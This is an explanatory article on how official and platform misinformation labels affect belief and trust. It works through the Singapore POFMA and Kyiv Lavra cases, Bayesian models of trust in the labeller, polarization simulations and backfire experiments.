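# Trust costs when official bodies label information as false or hostile

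## What a label can change, and for whom

A misinformation label is a short notice on a claim or its source that marks the claim as false, disputed, unverified or the work of a hostile power. Governments, social media platforms and professional fact-checkers have issued such labels for years, and AI systems now do too. *Interventions to Combat Misinformation* sorts the measures aimed at individual readers into four groups: teaching skills, nudging people through platform design, debunking, and labelling content. Debunking means correcting a false claim after people have seen it. Prebunking, which the paper includes under teaching skills, means warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they see it.

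Corrections and prebunking each have a weakness that comes from their timing. People often keep drawing inferences from a falsehood after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Prebunking comes before the falsehood, so its designers have to guess which tricks people will encounter, as *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) notes. A label usually appears with the claim, so it is a first warning for some readers but a late correction for anyone who already saw the same post without it.

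### What labels say, and who issues them

"False" is the bluntest wording. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets a minister order whoever published a false statement of fact to put up a notice saying so. The publisher need not delete or edit the original, according to the POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA Cases and Actions*, so the claim and the label appear together. In 2026 the government used this power on a claim about its own conduct. The Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* required The Online Citizen, a news site that had written about the appointment of the Attorney-General, to run notices on its own pages, on Facebook and Instagram, and in The Straits Times, a national newspaper. Each notice had to link to the government's account.

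A labeller who uses "disputed" claims only that somebody with standing disagrees. Facebook's first warning used this wording in a banner under the link preview, with a red exclamation mark and a line citing third-party fact-checkers, according to a catalogue of platform labels at Northeastern University. Facebook and Instagram later moved to a graded scale. Posts rated "Missing Context" or "Partly False" got a note, while those rated "False" or "Altered" got a cover over the whole post, according to the Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn't Enough*.

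"Unverified" means only that the labeller does not know. In practice it can appear very close to "false". The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Correction Direction under the POFMA 2019* dealt with an allegation that two Singaporeans had served in the Israeli army during the Gaza conflict. The ministry wrote that it had no information on whether this was true, but in the next paragraph it declared false the suggestion that the government was failing to act because of its ties with Israel. The Online Citizen complied with a direction that the same minister issued on 26 March 2026, but its *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) rejected the label on the ground that the targeted article drew inferences and did not state facts. Labellers invite that reply when they call an interpretation of somebody's motives false, but mostly not when they call a wrong date false.

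A "foreign" or "hostile" label describes the source of a claim, not its accuracy, and a hostile government can spread accurate information when it suits. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, applied such a label after a Russian drone struck the roof of the Dormition Cathedral at the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery, on the night of 15 June 2026. The center warned that Russian propaganda was passing off AI-generated images as proof of a Ukrainian provocation, according to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

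Every other kind of labeller also issued verdicts on content about the same strike. Agence France-Presse (AFP), an independent news agency with a fact-checking arm, examined three images. Two supposedly showed photographers setting up before the attack, and the third showed the cathedral in flames. An OpenAI tool found signs in all three of SynthID, a hidden watermark that marks a picture as made or edited with AI. Euronews (2026) used the same tool to fact-check pictures of waiting cameramen. The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra* reports that Meta first restricted posts containing the picture of the burning cathedral, then put "false information" labels on posts with authentic photographs and accurate reports of the fire. Nataliia Shknieieva, a user in Sydney, shared news of the damage and soon received a notice that her post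 was false, according to SBS's *How do social media platforms fact-check content, and is it working?* (2026). Meta blamed a technical error and removed the ratings.

It is hard to say who the labeller was in that case. The notices cited AFP, but AFP had checked only three pictures, and Meta's systems had applied the verdict to many other posts. Labels elsewhere can also involve more than one body. When the comedian Sammy Obeid did not comply with a correction order, Singapore's government had Meta and X show users in the country a correction that expressed its own judgement, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister for Digital Development and Information instructs POFMA Office*.

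Readers also can't go by the wording alone, because an interested party can use the vocabulary of fact-checking as easily as anyone else. On the day of the strike, Russia's foreign ministry called the accusation that Moscow had hit the monastery a "gross forgery", according to Fakti's *Zakharova said that Ukraine's claims about a Russian strike* (2026). How far a label should move a reader depends on what the reader thinks of the labeller. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, makes this precise.

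AI complicates labelling because many AI labels describe how a picture or text was made. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reported that in November 2026 X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) borrows a distinction from earlier work by Wittenberg and colleagues between process-based labels, which describe how content was made, and harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. The distinction matters for the third Kyiv picture, which was probably artificial although the fire was real. Readers who took "made with AI" to mean that the fire did not happen would be mistaken, even if the label was correct.

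### Four costs that often share one name

A label that works lowers belief in the false claim it is attached to. Labels can also do harm in at least four ways, and writers on the subject tend to call all of them "backfire". *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of platform design, uses the word both for a rise in general scepticism and for the impression that news without a label must be true. Both are real worries, but in the strict sense backfire is a rise in belief in the labelled claim itself. In the Kyiv case, backfire would mean that a reader sees the story of the waiting photographers marked false, decides that somebody wants it hidden, and believes it more than before.

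Labelling can reduce belief in true information in two ways. First, a labeller may mark a true claim as false by mistake, as Meta did, and readers may then believe it less. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect. It should most affect people who trust the labeller, since people who ignore labels also ignore the wrong ones. *Belief in False Information* (2026), a literature review, lists blind trust in flags among the side effects of labelling. Second, even when every label is correct, repeated warnings about falsehood may make people doubt accurate claims that nobody labelled. This is a spillover, a change in belief about something other than the labelled claim.

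Labelling some false posts may also make unlabelled ones seem more credible. A missing warning is ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody has checked the post yet or that somebody checked it and it passed. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* quotes this argument from the researchers who named the implied truth effect. To the extent that readers assume an untagged headline has passed a check, warnings on some false headlines make the untagged ones look more accurate. A labeller who catches only the crudest fakes could therefore make subtler ones more believable.

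A label can also reduce trust in the labeller without changing a reader's belief about the claim. After the Kyiv labels appeared, Serhii Shumylo, a Ukrainian associate professor, wrote on Facebook that the platform seemed to be running a targeted operation to block reports of the bombing. Shumylo plainly still believed the strike had happened, but was suspicious of Facebook. This loss of trust is especially awkward for a government. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026) gives the erosion of public trust in institutions as one reason to fight falsehoods, so a correction that lowers trust in the government works against part of its purpose.

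The costs need separate measurements. An experiment that shows people only labelled falsehoods can detect backfire but will miss the other three. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, avoided this problem by asking participants separately about false claims, true claims and trust in institutions such as journalism and science.

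### Discernment and calibration

A warning that lowers belief in false claims improves readers' judgment only if it lowers their belief in true claims by less, or not at all. Discernment measures this as average belief in true claims minus average belief in false claims. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend judging interventions by how well people tell true content from false.

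Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated reader considers each of 100 claims 80% likely to be true, about 80 of them are true.

The two can diverge, as an invented example shows. A reader sees 100 claims, half of them true. Of the 50 that seem plausible to the reader, 40 are true, and of the 50 that seem doubtful, 10 are true. The reader gives each plausible claim an 80% chance of being true and each doubtful one 20%, which is perfect calibration. The reader then sees a general warning that much of what circulates online is false, and lowers every estimate by ten percentage points.

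| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the plausible claims (80% are true) | 80% | 70% |
| Confidence in the doubtful claims (20% are true) | 20% | 10% |
| Average belief in the true claims | 68% | 58% |
| Average belief in the false claims | 32% | 22% |
| Discernment | 36 points | 36 points |

The warning lowered belief in true and false claims by the same number of percentage points, so the reader looks more sceptical but discernment has not changed. Calibration has got worse, because the reader now gives 70% to claims that are true 80% of the time. A researcher who asked only about false claims would miss both results and report that the warning cut belief in false claims by almost a third.

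The same warning could have helped a more credulous reader who started at 90% and 30% for the same two piles. Marking everything down by ten points brings this reader to 80% and 20%, which matches the evidence. Discernment again stays at 36 points, but calibration is now perfect. So a warning that only adds doubt does good or harm depending on whether its readers believed too much or too little beforehand. To raise discernment, a warning has to reduce belief in false claims more than in true ones. If belief in the false claims had fallen to 22% while belief in the true ones stayed at 68%, discernment would have grown from 36 points to 46.

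How sceptical real readers are to begin with therefore has to be measured. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news and are slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. If people also lean towards doubt outside surveys, general warnings make many of them more sceptical still. They may not lean that way, though. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that a study's design can itself produce scepticism, for instance when participants see more false items than true ones. Most ordinary feeds contain far more true content than false, so a general loss of belief there affects many true claims for every false one.

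### Saying "I don't trust them" and resisting the label

Much of the worry about labels concerns people who already distrust whoever issues them. Surveys used to find these people measure attitudes towards a profession, but those attitudes do not show whether labels will fail on the people who hold them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) reproduces a typical question about how often people think they can trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly.

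To test whether people who distrust a labeller resist its labels, a researcher shows a claim with its label to a random half of them and without it to the rest, then compares how strongly each half believes the claim. If there is no difference, they resist the label. If the labelled half believes the claim more, the label has backfired. If the labelled half believes it less, the label has worked despite their stated distrust, which is what Martel and Rand (2024) found on average in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*.

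Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why the two measurements disagree. People may accept that one particular headline is false while keeping a low opinion of fact-checkers in general. They may respect the fact-checkers' skill but object to which claims they choose to check. The label may simply prompt readers to look more closely and spot the problem for themselves. In all three cases, the change of belief is genuine. But people may also fear for their reputation if they endorse something that carries a public warning, in which case the label has changed what they are willing to say, perhaps without changing what they think. Alternatively, the survey answers may be unreliable. Some Republicans may voice distrust of fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without holding the view very deeply.

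Asking people which labels work can't replace testing the labels in an experiment. American adults surveyed by Jia and Lee (2024) in *Journalistic interventions matter* rated labels from professional fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms. But *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found in an experiment that warnings attributed to AI reduced people's willingness to share false posts the most.

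Reported trust also varies with how narrowly researchers ask about it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Trump supporters, who as a group are wary of fact-checkers, rated most of the individual fact-checks they saw as at least somewhat trustworthy. General questions about trust are still worth asking because they directly test whether labelling has damaged the labeller's standing. A label can lower both a reader's belief in a false claim and their trust in the label's issuer, and a study can detect this only if it measures both.

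## What a reader can rationally infer from a label

Someone who tells a survey that they distrust fact-checkers may think that fact-checkers make mistakes, that they go after one side, or that they cover things up. Bayes' rule treats these complaints very differently, because it has no place for trust in general. What counts is how likely the reader thinks a label would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The chance of a label on a true claim divided by the chance of a label on a false one is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is then:

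odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A ratio below one lowers belief in the claim, a ratio of one leaves it unchanged, and a ratio above one raises it. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, write the same rule with logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. On that scale, a label shifts belief by the same amount for everyone who agrees about the ratio, whatever they believed before.

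### One label, three opinions of the labeller

Suppose there is a rumour that a town's drinking water failed a safety test and that officials kept quiet about it. The government labels the rumour false. Before that, Ines, Tomas and Ruth each gave it a 0.60 chance of being true (odds of 1.5 to 1). They differ only in what they think of the government's habits.

| | Ines | Tomas | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
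| Share of true rumours the government labels | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of false rumours the government labels | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.125 | 1 | 2 |
| Belief before the label | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Belief after the label | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Ines's result is easy to check by counting. Of 100 rumours like this one, 60 are true and 40 are false. If the government labels 6 of the true ones and 32 of the false ones, then 6 of the 38 labelled rumours are true, or about 16%.

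Tomas thinks the government labels whatever embarrasses it, true or not. The label therefore gives him no information about a claim's truth, whether the government labels 5% of all claims or 95%.

Ruth thinks the government labels half of the true rumours that embarrass it but only a quarter of the false ones, because most false rumours die out on their own. To her, a label is therefore evidence that the rumour is true, so her belief in it rises. This is backfire in the strict sense, and it involves no mistake in reasoning. Tomas and Ruth might give a pollster the same answer about trusting the government, but only Ruth's kind of distrust makes a label raise belief in the rumour.

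All three apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they can't all be right about the government. If it behaves as Ines thinks, only about 16% of the rumours it labels are true, and Ruth, who gives them a 75% chance of being true, is badly calibrated. If it behaves as Ruth thinks, the label has misled Ines. Bayes' rule guarantees only that readers draw the right conclusion from what they already believe about the labeller. The rule also applies when the government doesn't label the rumour. Ines should then raise her belief that it is true to 0.87, which is the reasoning behind the implied truth effect, while Ruth should lower hers to 0.50.

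### Doubt about the labeller

Readers seldom know a labeller's habits this well. Suppose two more people, Karim and Lena, think the government is equally likely to be honest or self-serving. An honest government would label 80% of false rumours and 10% of true ones, while a self-serving one would label half of all rumours, whether true or false. Karim thinks there is a 90% chance that the water rumour is true, and Lena thinks there is a 20% chance.

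When the label appears, Karim and Lena can each compare how likely an honest government and a self-serving one were to issue it. For Karim, the chance is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17 for an honest government and 0.50 for a self-serving one. Karim's belief that the government is honest therefore drops from 0.50 to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.50), or about 0.25. For Lena, the chance is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.66 for an honest government and 0.50 for a self-serving one, so her belief that the government is honest rises from 0.50 to 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.50), or about 0.57.

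Both also become more doubtful about the rumour. Karim goes from 0.90 to 0.81 and Lena from 0.20 to 0.10. They are still about 70 percentage points apart, but now they disagree about the government as well. If it then labels a rumour on another subject, about which both had been at 0.50, Karim ends at 0.41 and Lena at 0.29. They differ on this second rumour because their disagreement about the water left them with different views of the government.

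Karim's reasoning is sound up to a point, though it may look circular because it uses a belief to dismiss evidence against that belief. Someone who knows that the water failed its test has reason to trust a government less if it denies this. But someone whose certainty has no basis can reason in the same way.

People do reason this way, at least in simple cases. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues gave participants either expected claims or surprising ones, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants heard the claim from a nurse and others from a drug addict. Surprising claims lowered participants' opinion of the source, and their opinion of the source affected how much they believed the claim.

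*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theory paper, models a partly trusting person's view as a weighted mixture, with weight τ on the official account of how the evidence arises and weight 1 − τ on some other account. An onlooker who takes the official account for granted would think this person was breaking Bayes' rule, but the person is following it. Karim and Lena each have a τ of one half. For both, the chance of a label is 0.30 if the rumour is true and 0.65 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.46, compared with 0.125 under full trust.

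The paper also notes that under this kind of doubt the absolute rates may matter as well as their ratio. Suppose an honest government labelled only 8% of false rumours and 1% of true ones. The ratio is still 0.125, so someone who fully trusted the government would react exactly as Ines did. A half-trusting reader would hardly react, moving from 0.60 to 0.57, whereas the more active labeller would have moved the same reader to 0.41. Because an honest government would seldom label anything, the half-trusting reader infers that any given label probably came from a self-serving one. A labeller who acts rarely in the hope of seeming restrained may therefore persuade half-trusting readers less.

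### A model of why an authority debunks

Karim and Lena considered only two kinds of government, with labelling rates fixed in advance. Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, derived the rates from motives. Observers in their model use inverse planning: they assume that the authority picks whichever action serves its goals best, and they work backwards from the action to the goals. The authority can either debunk a claim or do nothing, and observers assume that it compares the total utility of each action *a*:

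$$U_{total}(a) = \alpha_{target}\,U_{target}(a) + \alpha_{accuracy}\,U_{accuracy}(a)$$

The target is the side the claim comes from. Debunking harms it, so U_target is −1 for debunking and 0 for doing nothing. The weight α_target is the authority's perceived bias. It runs from −0.5, for an authority that gains when the target suffers, to 0.5, for one that wants to protect the target. The weight α_accuracy is the accuracy motive, or how much the authority cares whether the claim is true, and runs from 0 to 1.

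U_accuracy is highest when the response fits the claim. Debunking is the ideal response to a claim that is certainly false, and doing nothing is ideal for one that is certainly true. If L is the probability that the claim is true, debunking misses the ideal by L and doing nothing misses it by 1 − L. The advantage of debunking over doing nothing then comes to

$$D = \alpha_{accuracy}(1 - 2L) - \alpha_{target}$$

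When L is one half, the accuracy term vanishes and bias alone decides.

Observers don't expect the authority to always choose the better option. Under the softmax rule, the chance of an action is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility and β controls how reliably the authority takes the better option. Radkani and colleagues set β to 10, so the chance of debunking is 1 / (1 + e^(−10D)), where D is the utility of debunking minus the utility of not debunking. That chance is 50% when D is 0, 73% when D is 0.1 and over 99% when D is 0.5.

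Putting numbers into these equations shows what a debunking is worth to people with different opinions of the authority.

| Motives the observer ascribes to the authority | Chance it debunks a claim that is 80% likely to be true | Chance it debunks a claim that is 20% likely to be true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy motive 0.8, no bias | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.01 |
| Accuracy motive 0.2, no bias | 23.1% | 76.9% | 0.30 |
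| Accuracy motive 0.2, bias against the target (−0.3) | 85.8% | 98.5% | 0.87 |
| Accuracy motive 0.2, bias towards the target (+0.3) | 1.5% | 14.2% | 0.10 |

An authority that cares little about accuracy and dislikes the target would debunk almost anything the target says, so readers learn little from its debunkings. An authority that cares just as little about accuracy but likes the target rarely debunks the target's claims, and does so mostly when they are false.

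Observers don't know the motives, so they revise all their beliefs together. In the formula below, α stands for both motives:

$$P(L, \alpha \mid a) \propto P(a \mid L, \alpha)\,P(L, \alpha)$$

After seeing a debunking, a rational reader considers each combination of a probability that the claim is true and a pair of motives, and gives it more weight if it made the debunking likely and less if it made the debunking surprising. Karim and Lena did the same with two kinds of government.

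The model has the authority respond directly to L, so observers assume it knows how likely the claim is to be true. This simplification matters for labels because observers can suspect the authority of carelessness or bias but not of ignorance. Young and de-Wit's model includes ignorance. In it, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert answers at random, and a fully biased source says whatever suits its side, regardless of the truth.

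### When debunking brought the two sides together

Radkani and colleagues ran 243 pairs of simulations. Each pair had two groups with different views of the claims made by one side of a dispute, such as a dispute over election fraud. Believers thought the claims were on average 80% likely to be true, while doubters thought they were 20% likely. Both groups started with the same opinion of an authority, then watched it debunk five of the claims.

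The number 243 comes from combining five settings with three values each. One setting was how certain both groups were about the topic. The other four were the average and the certainty of their beliefs about the authority's accuracy motive and about its bias. After each debunking, the program summarized an observer's beliefs about the claims, the accuracy motive and the bias as three separate distributions, which became the starting point for the next debunking. Separating them discards conditional beliefs such as "if the claims are true, the authority must be biased", which a real observer would probably keep.

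The two groups converged in a minority of the simulations. In one of these, both groups were sure that the authority was impartial and cared a lot about accuracy, but were unsure of their own views on the topic. After five debunkings, both thought the claims were more likely false than true. The first debunking gave the believers a reason to doubt the authority, but they were so sure of its impartiality and commitment to accuracy that they revised their views of the claims instead.

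Debunking failed when groups were confident about the topic but unsure about the authority. They kept their views of the topic and came to disagree about the authority. The believers decided that the authority cared nothing for accuracy and was strongly biased against their side, while the doubters decided that it cared a lot about accuracy and had at most a slight bias.

Across all the simulations, convergence was more likely when people were uncertain about the topic, when they thought the authority cared about accuracy, and when they thought it was impartial or biased towards the side whose claim it debunked. But uncertainty about the topic no longer made convergence more likely if both groups initially thought the authority cared little about accuracy.

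An authority biased in favour of a rumour's believers is persuasive when it debunks the rumour, because it has a motive to keep quiet, but only if people are sure of the bias. Radkani and colleagues give the example of Fox News, a conservative channel, calling Arizona for Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. When people in the simulations were unsure of the bias, the believers quickly concluded that the authority had been against them all along, and the two groups continued to disagree. A government that recruits an apparent ally of the believers to debunk a rumour runs the same risk, since they may stop regarding that person as an ally.

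In a few simulations, the groups ended up further apart than they started. Both lowered their belief in the claims, but the doubters lowered theirs more.

Silence also influenced the observers. Radkani and colleagues reran their two example cases with an authority that debunked one claim and did nothing the other four times. In the case where the groups had previously come to agree that the claims were false, they now converged towards believing them. Under this model, an authority that debunks one in five of a source's claims may help the source more than it hurts it.

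In a second set of simulations, the authority moved to a related topic. Both groups started with the same belief, 50%, and were very uncertain, but they kept the opinions of the authority they had formed in the first dispute. After five more debunkings, the median gap between the groups on the new topic was about 8 percentage points. The gap was more than 13 points in a quarter of the simulations, and the largest was about 30. It was widest when the former believers had become certain that the authority did not care about accuracy, or fairly certain that it was biased against views like theirs. In some simulations where they still had a little faith in its accuracy, the authority's debunking succeeded on the new topic and regained some of their trust.

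The median disagreement of 8 points is small compared with the 60 points that separated the groups on the original topic, but the authority created it among people who had agreed. Radkani and colleagues apply this finding to election monitors, and expect debunking to work best when it comes from bodies with a reputation for honesty in both camps. They add that debunking will also affect that reputation.

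### What it takes for a label to backfire

In all 243 simulations, debunking either lowered the simulated believers' belief in the claims or failed to lower it, but never strengthened it. MIT's *Model reveals why debunking election misinformation often doesn't work* (2024), a news article about this research, nevertheless opens by saying that debunking can make people cling more tightly to their original position.

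In the formula for D, a higher chance that the claim is true reduces the advantage of debunking when the accuracy motive is above zero, and makes no difference when the motive is zero. So whatever motives observers ascribe to the authority, they think it at least as likely to debunk a false claim as a true one. Even if they think it is extremely biased, the likelihood ratio can't go above one. At one, which is Tomas's position, a debunking gives no information about whether the claim is true.

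Radkani and colleagues point out that backfire would require observers to suspect that the authority gains specifically from spreading falsehoods. In their equation, that would mean an accuracy motive below zero. With a motive of −0.1 and no bias, the authority would debunk 65% of the claims that are 80% likely to be true and only 35% of those that are 20% likely to be true, a ratio of about 1.8, close to Ruth's.

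The belief that a labeller works against the truth is much stronger than ordinary distrust. A reader may be unsure whether the government behaves as Ines thinks or as Ruth thinks. By Bayes' rule, a label raises this reader's belief in the rumour only if the reader is at least 74% sure that Ruth is right. Someone who is 60% sure that the government hides the truth should still believe the rumour less after seeing it labelled false. Labels may therefore rarely backfire even when distrust of the labeller is widespread, and only experiments can show how often they do.

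Earlier models of testimony disagreed on this assumption, and Collins and colleagues contrast two of them. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers as if by tossing a coin, so at worst its answers provide no information. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for an "anti-reliable" source, whose statements are evidence that the opposite is true. For example, a buyer treats a used-car dealer as anti-reliable if the dealer praises one car over another and the buyer concludes that the other must be better.

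An anti-reliable government, one that systematically labels truths as false, has to know which rumours are true. Readers like Ruth must therefore believe that it is well informed as well as dishonest. That belief is much more plausible for a rumour about what officials are hiding than for a rumour about whether garlic cures a cold. Readers who think the labeller is stupid, lazy or merely partisan have reason to ignore its labels but no reason to believe the opposite.

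Olsson's model also has problems as an account of how trust should develop. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call some earlier simulation results for it "disastrous". They ran their own simulations and got somewhat more favorable results for agents who communicate and adjust their trust, but found the results hard to interpret.

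### People who move away from the evidence

In another family of models, disagreement itself causes distrust, without anyone inferring motives. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) aims to explain how researchers who share their data and want the same thing can still end up in hostile camps. Its example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics.

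The simulated scientists choose between a treatment that is known to work half the time and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who think the new treatment is better try it and report the results to everybody. Each scientist trusts a report less, the further the reporter's belief is from their own. If Ian reports evidence E, Jill's confidence that E really happened is

$$P_f(E) = \max\{1 - d\,m\,(1 - P_i(E)),\ 0\}$$

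Here P_i(E) is the probability Jill would have assigned to the evidence before Ian reported it, d is the distance between their beliefs, and m sets how fast mistrust grows with distance. Suppose Jill had thought the evidence 75% likely, and m is 2. If Ian's belief differs from hers by 0.25, his report raises her confidence in the evidence to 87.5%. At a distance of 0.5 it stays at 75%, and she ignores him. At 0.8 it drops to 60%, so she thinks the evidence less likely because Ian reported it.

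Jill then updates her belief in the hypothesis H by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

$$P_f(H) = P_i(H \mid E)\,P_f(E) + P_i(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P_f(\text{not } E)$$

A reader who is unsure whether evidence is real averages what she would believe if it were real and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by her confidence in each possibility. When her confidence in the evidence falls below its starting value, she moves away from the conclusion it supports, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating.

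They claim only that it is reasonable to judge colleagues by whether their conclusions seem right, not that the rule is rational. They also note that one can restate the formula in ordinary Bayesian terms, as a belief about when Ian would report such evidence. For Jill's belief to fall from 75% to 60%, she must think Ian is twice as likely to report the result if it did not happen as if it did. Ruth makes the same assumption about the government, but Jill makes it only because she and Ian disagree.

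O'Connor and Weatherall also ran a milder version, in which scientists ignore distant colleagues but never update against them. Half of those simulations ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. Polarization can therefore arise in these simulations without backfire. Adding backfire made polarization slightly more common, drove the sceptics' belief in the better treatment below 1%, and generally left more scientists with the false belief.

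A little remaining trust changes the outcome. When scientists discounted distant colleagues heavily but never entirely, every group eventually agreed, although this took two to three times as long on average as with full trust. Many labels together may still matter even if each one shifts the most hostile readers only slightly, provided those readers don't lose all their trust.

A 2016 study by Cook and Lewandowsky, which also used Bayesian networks, found that conservatives who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change became more sceptical about it. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this finding with anti-updating. Radkani and colleagues cite the same study when discussing observers who think an authority gains by spreading falsehoods. On that reading, people who suspect climate scientists of conspiring take a stronger consensus as a sign of a better-organised conspiracy.

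Mistrust can also spread between topics in this family of models. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, gave each agent beliefs about two unrelated questions and based trust on agreement over both. When the agents were divided on one question, they often divided on the other too, and their positions on the two were more closely correlated than if they had treated each question separately. The authority in Radkani's model spreads division only to topics where its supposed bias would still apply, whereas in Weatherall and O'Connor's model division can spread between unrelated questions, because a vaccine sceptic discounts whatever vaccine supporters report about anything.

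All the agents in these simulations report honest data, so ignoring anyone can only do harm. Real sources sometimes mislead on purpose. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the heads of major tobacco firms created in 1954 and which spread selected results about smoking. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one member of the network is permanently biased, and the group's beliefs become much more accurate when members can discount a source. A reader who distrusts labels is therefore making a mistake only if the labels deserve more trust than the reader gives them.

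### From simulations to people

A simulation can prove that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, which is why Weatherall and O'Connor call their work "how possibly" modelling. The simulations described here prove that people can watch the same debunking, reason consistently and still end up disagreeing about both the claim and the debunker, without stupidity, bad faith or wishful thinking on either side.

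The simulations don't show how often convergence would occur among real readers. It was rare among the 243 pairs partly because Radkani and colleagues gave every combination of settings equal weight, including combinations that may describe hardly anyone. If most people are unsure about a rumour and think reasonably well of the labeller, most debunkings could succeed even if the model is perfectly accurate. To forecast a label's effect on real readers, a researcher would first have to ask them how often they think the labeller labels true claims and how often it labels false ones.

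Radkani and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their work is that it includes no comparison with human judgments. The closest test is of a related model of how onlookers interpret punishment. *What people learn from punishment* reports three preregistered experiments with 1,254 participants. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), participants read about authorities in imaginary villages who punished acts with no obvious real-world counterpart, and sometimes learned that the offender was the authority's ally or rival. They rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives before and after the punishment, and the model predicted their answers well. This supports the idea that people judge an act and an authority together. But the participants had no long-held opinions about the villages, and in the simulations such opinions were the most common reason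 debunking failed.

Young and de-Wit tested their model on claims about government policy in a fictional democracy. Participants judged what a character in a dialogue should believe after hearing from a source, and the model predicted those judgments successfully in two studies. People find it easier to stay calm when judging what someone else should believe than when revising their own political beliefs.

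Two other experiments found that people departed from the rational models, in opposite directions. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, gave 314 American adults a medical puzzle in which two people with different starting beliefs should, by Bayes' rule, grow further apart after seeing the same pair of test results. Participants were more likely than a control group to become surer of their initial view (45% against 31%), but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the groups. A model of someone who can keep only two hypotheses in mind at a time fitted the answers better than a model of perfect Bayesian reasoning. Karim's inference requires a reader to consider several combinations of claim and motive at once, and many people may not manage that. If they don't, labels would divide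 real readers less than the rational models suggest.

Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found a reaction too lopsided for a simple theory of trust to explain. American adults read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, sometimes together with the same speaker's position on abortion. When respondents disagreed with the speaker about abortion, the argument for the agreement left support 13 percentage points lower than the same argument did on its own, and 11 points lower than among people who had read nothing. This effect disappeared when different speakers made the two statements. These results fit the idea that people use the abortion stance to judge the speaker's competence or goals.

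Agreement about abortion, however, added only about 2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Under simple Bayesian trust, people's opinion of an argument from an unknown speaker should be an average of what they would think if the speaker agreed with them and what they would think if the speaker disagreed, weighted by how likely they consider each. If learning of disagreement lowers their opinion, learning of agreement has to raise it. A 13-point loss and a 2-point gain fit the theory only if respondents had assumed, with about 84% confidence, that an unknown speaker shared their view on abortion. Bonomi prefers another explanation, in which moral conflict makes people distance themselves from whatever they associate with the other camp. The experiment tested policy arguments, not labels, but if readers treat labellers the same way, a labeller that takes sides on a moral issue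 could lose its opponents' trust without gaining any from its supporters.

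## Experiments on labels seen by people who distrust the labeller

Much of the fear that labels backfire comes from an experiment in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story about President George W. Bush defending the invasion of Iraq in a speech. For some of them, the story added a correction citing the Duelfer Report, the official US account of Iraq's weapons, which had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. Everyone then rated a statement that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them. Among conservatives, 32% of those who had not read the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who had. Among the other students, agreement was 22% without the correction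 and 13% with it.

Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the media explained this. They argued that a reader who distrusts a news outlet should ignore its corrections, not become more convinced of the opposite. That is true of a reader like Tomas, who learns nothing from a label, but not of one like Ruth, who takes a denial as a sign of a cover-up. Nyhan and Reifler preferred the explanation that people argue in their heads against unwelcome facts, and that some argue so hard that they end up with more reasons for their old view than they started with.

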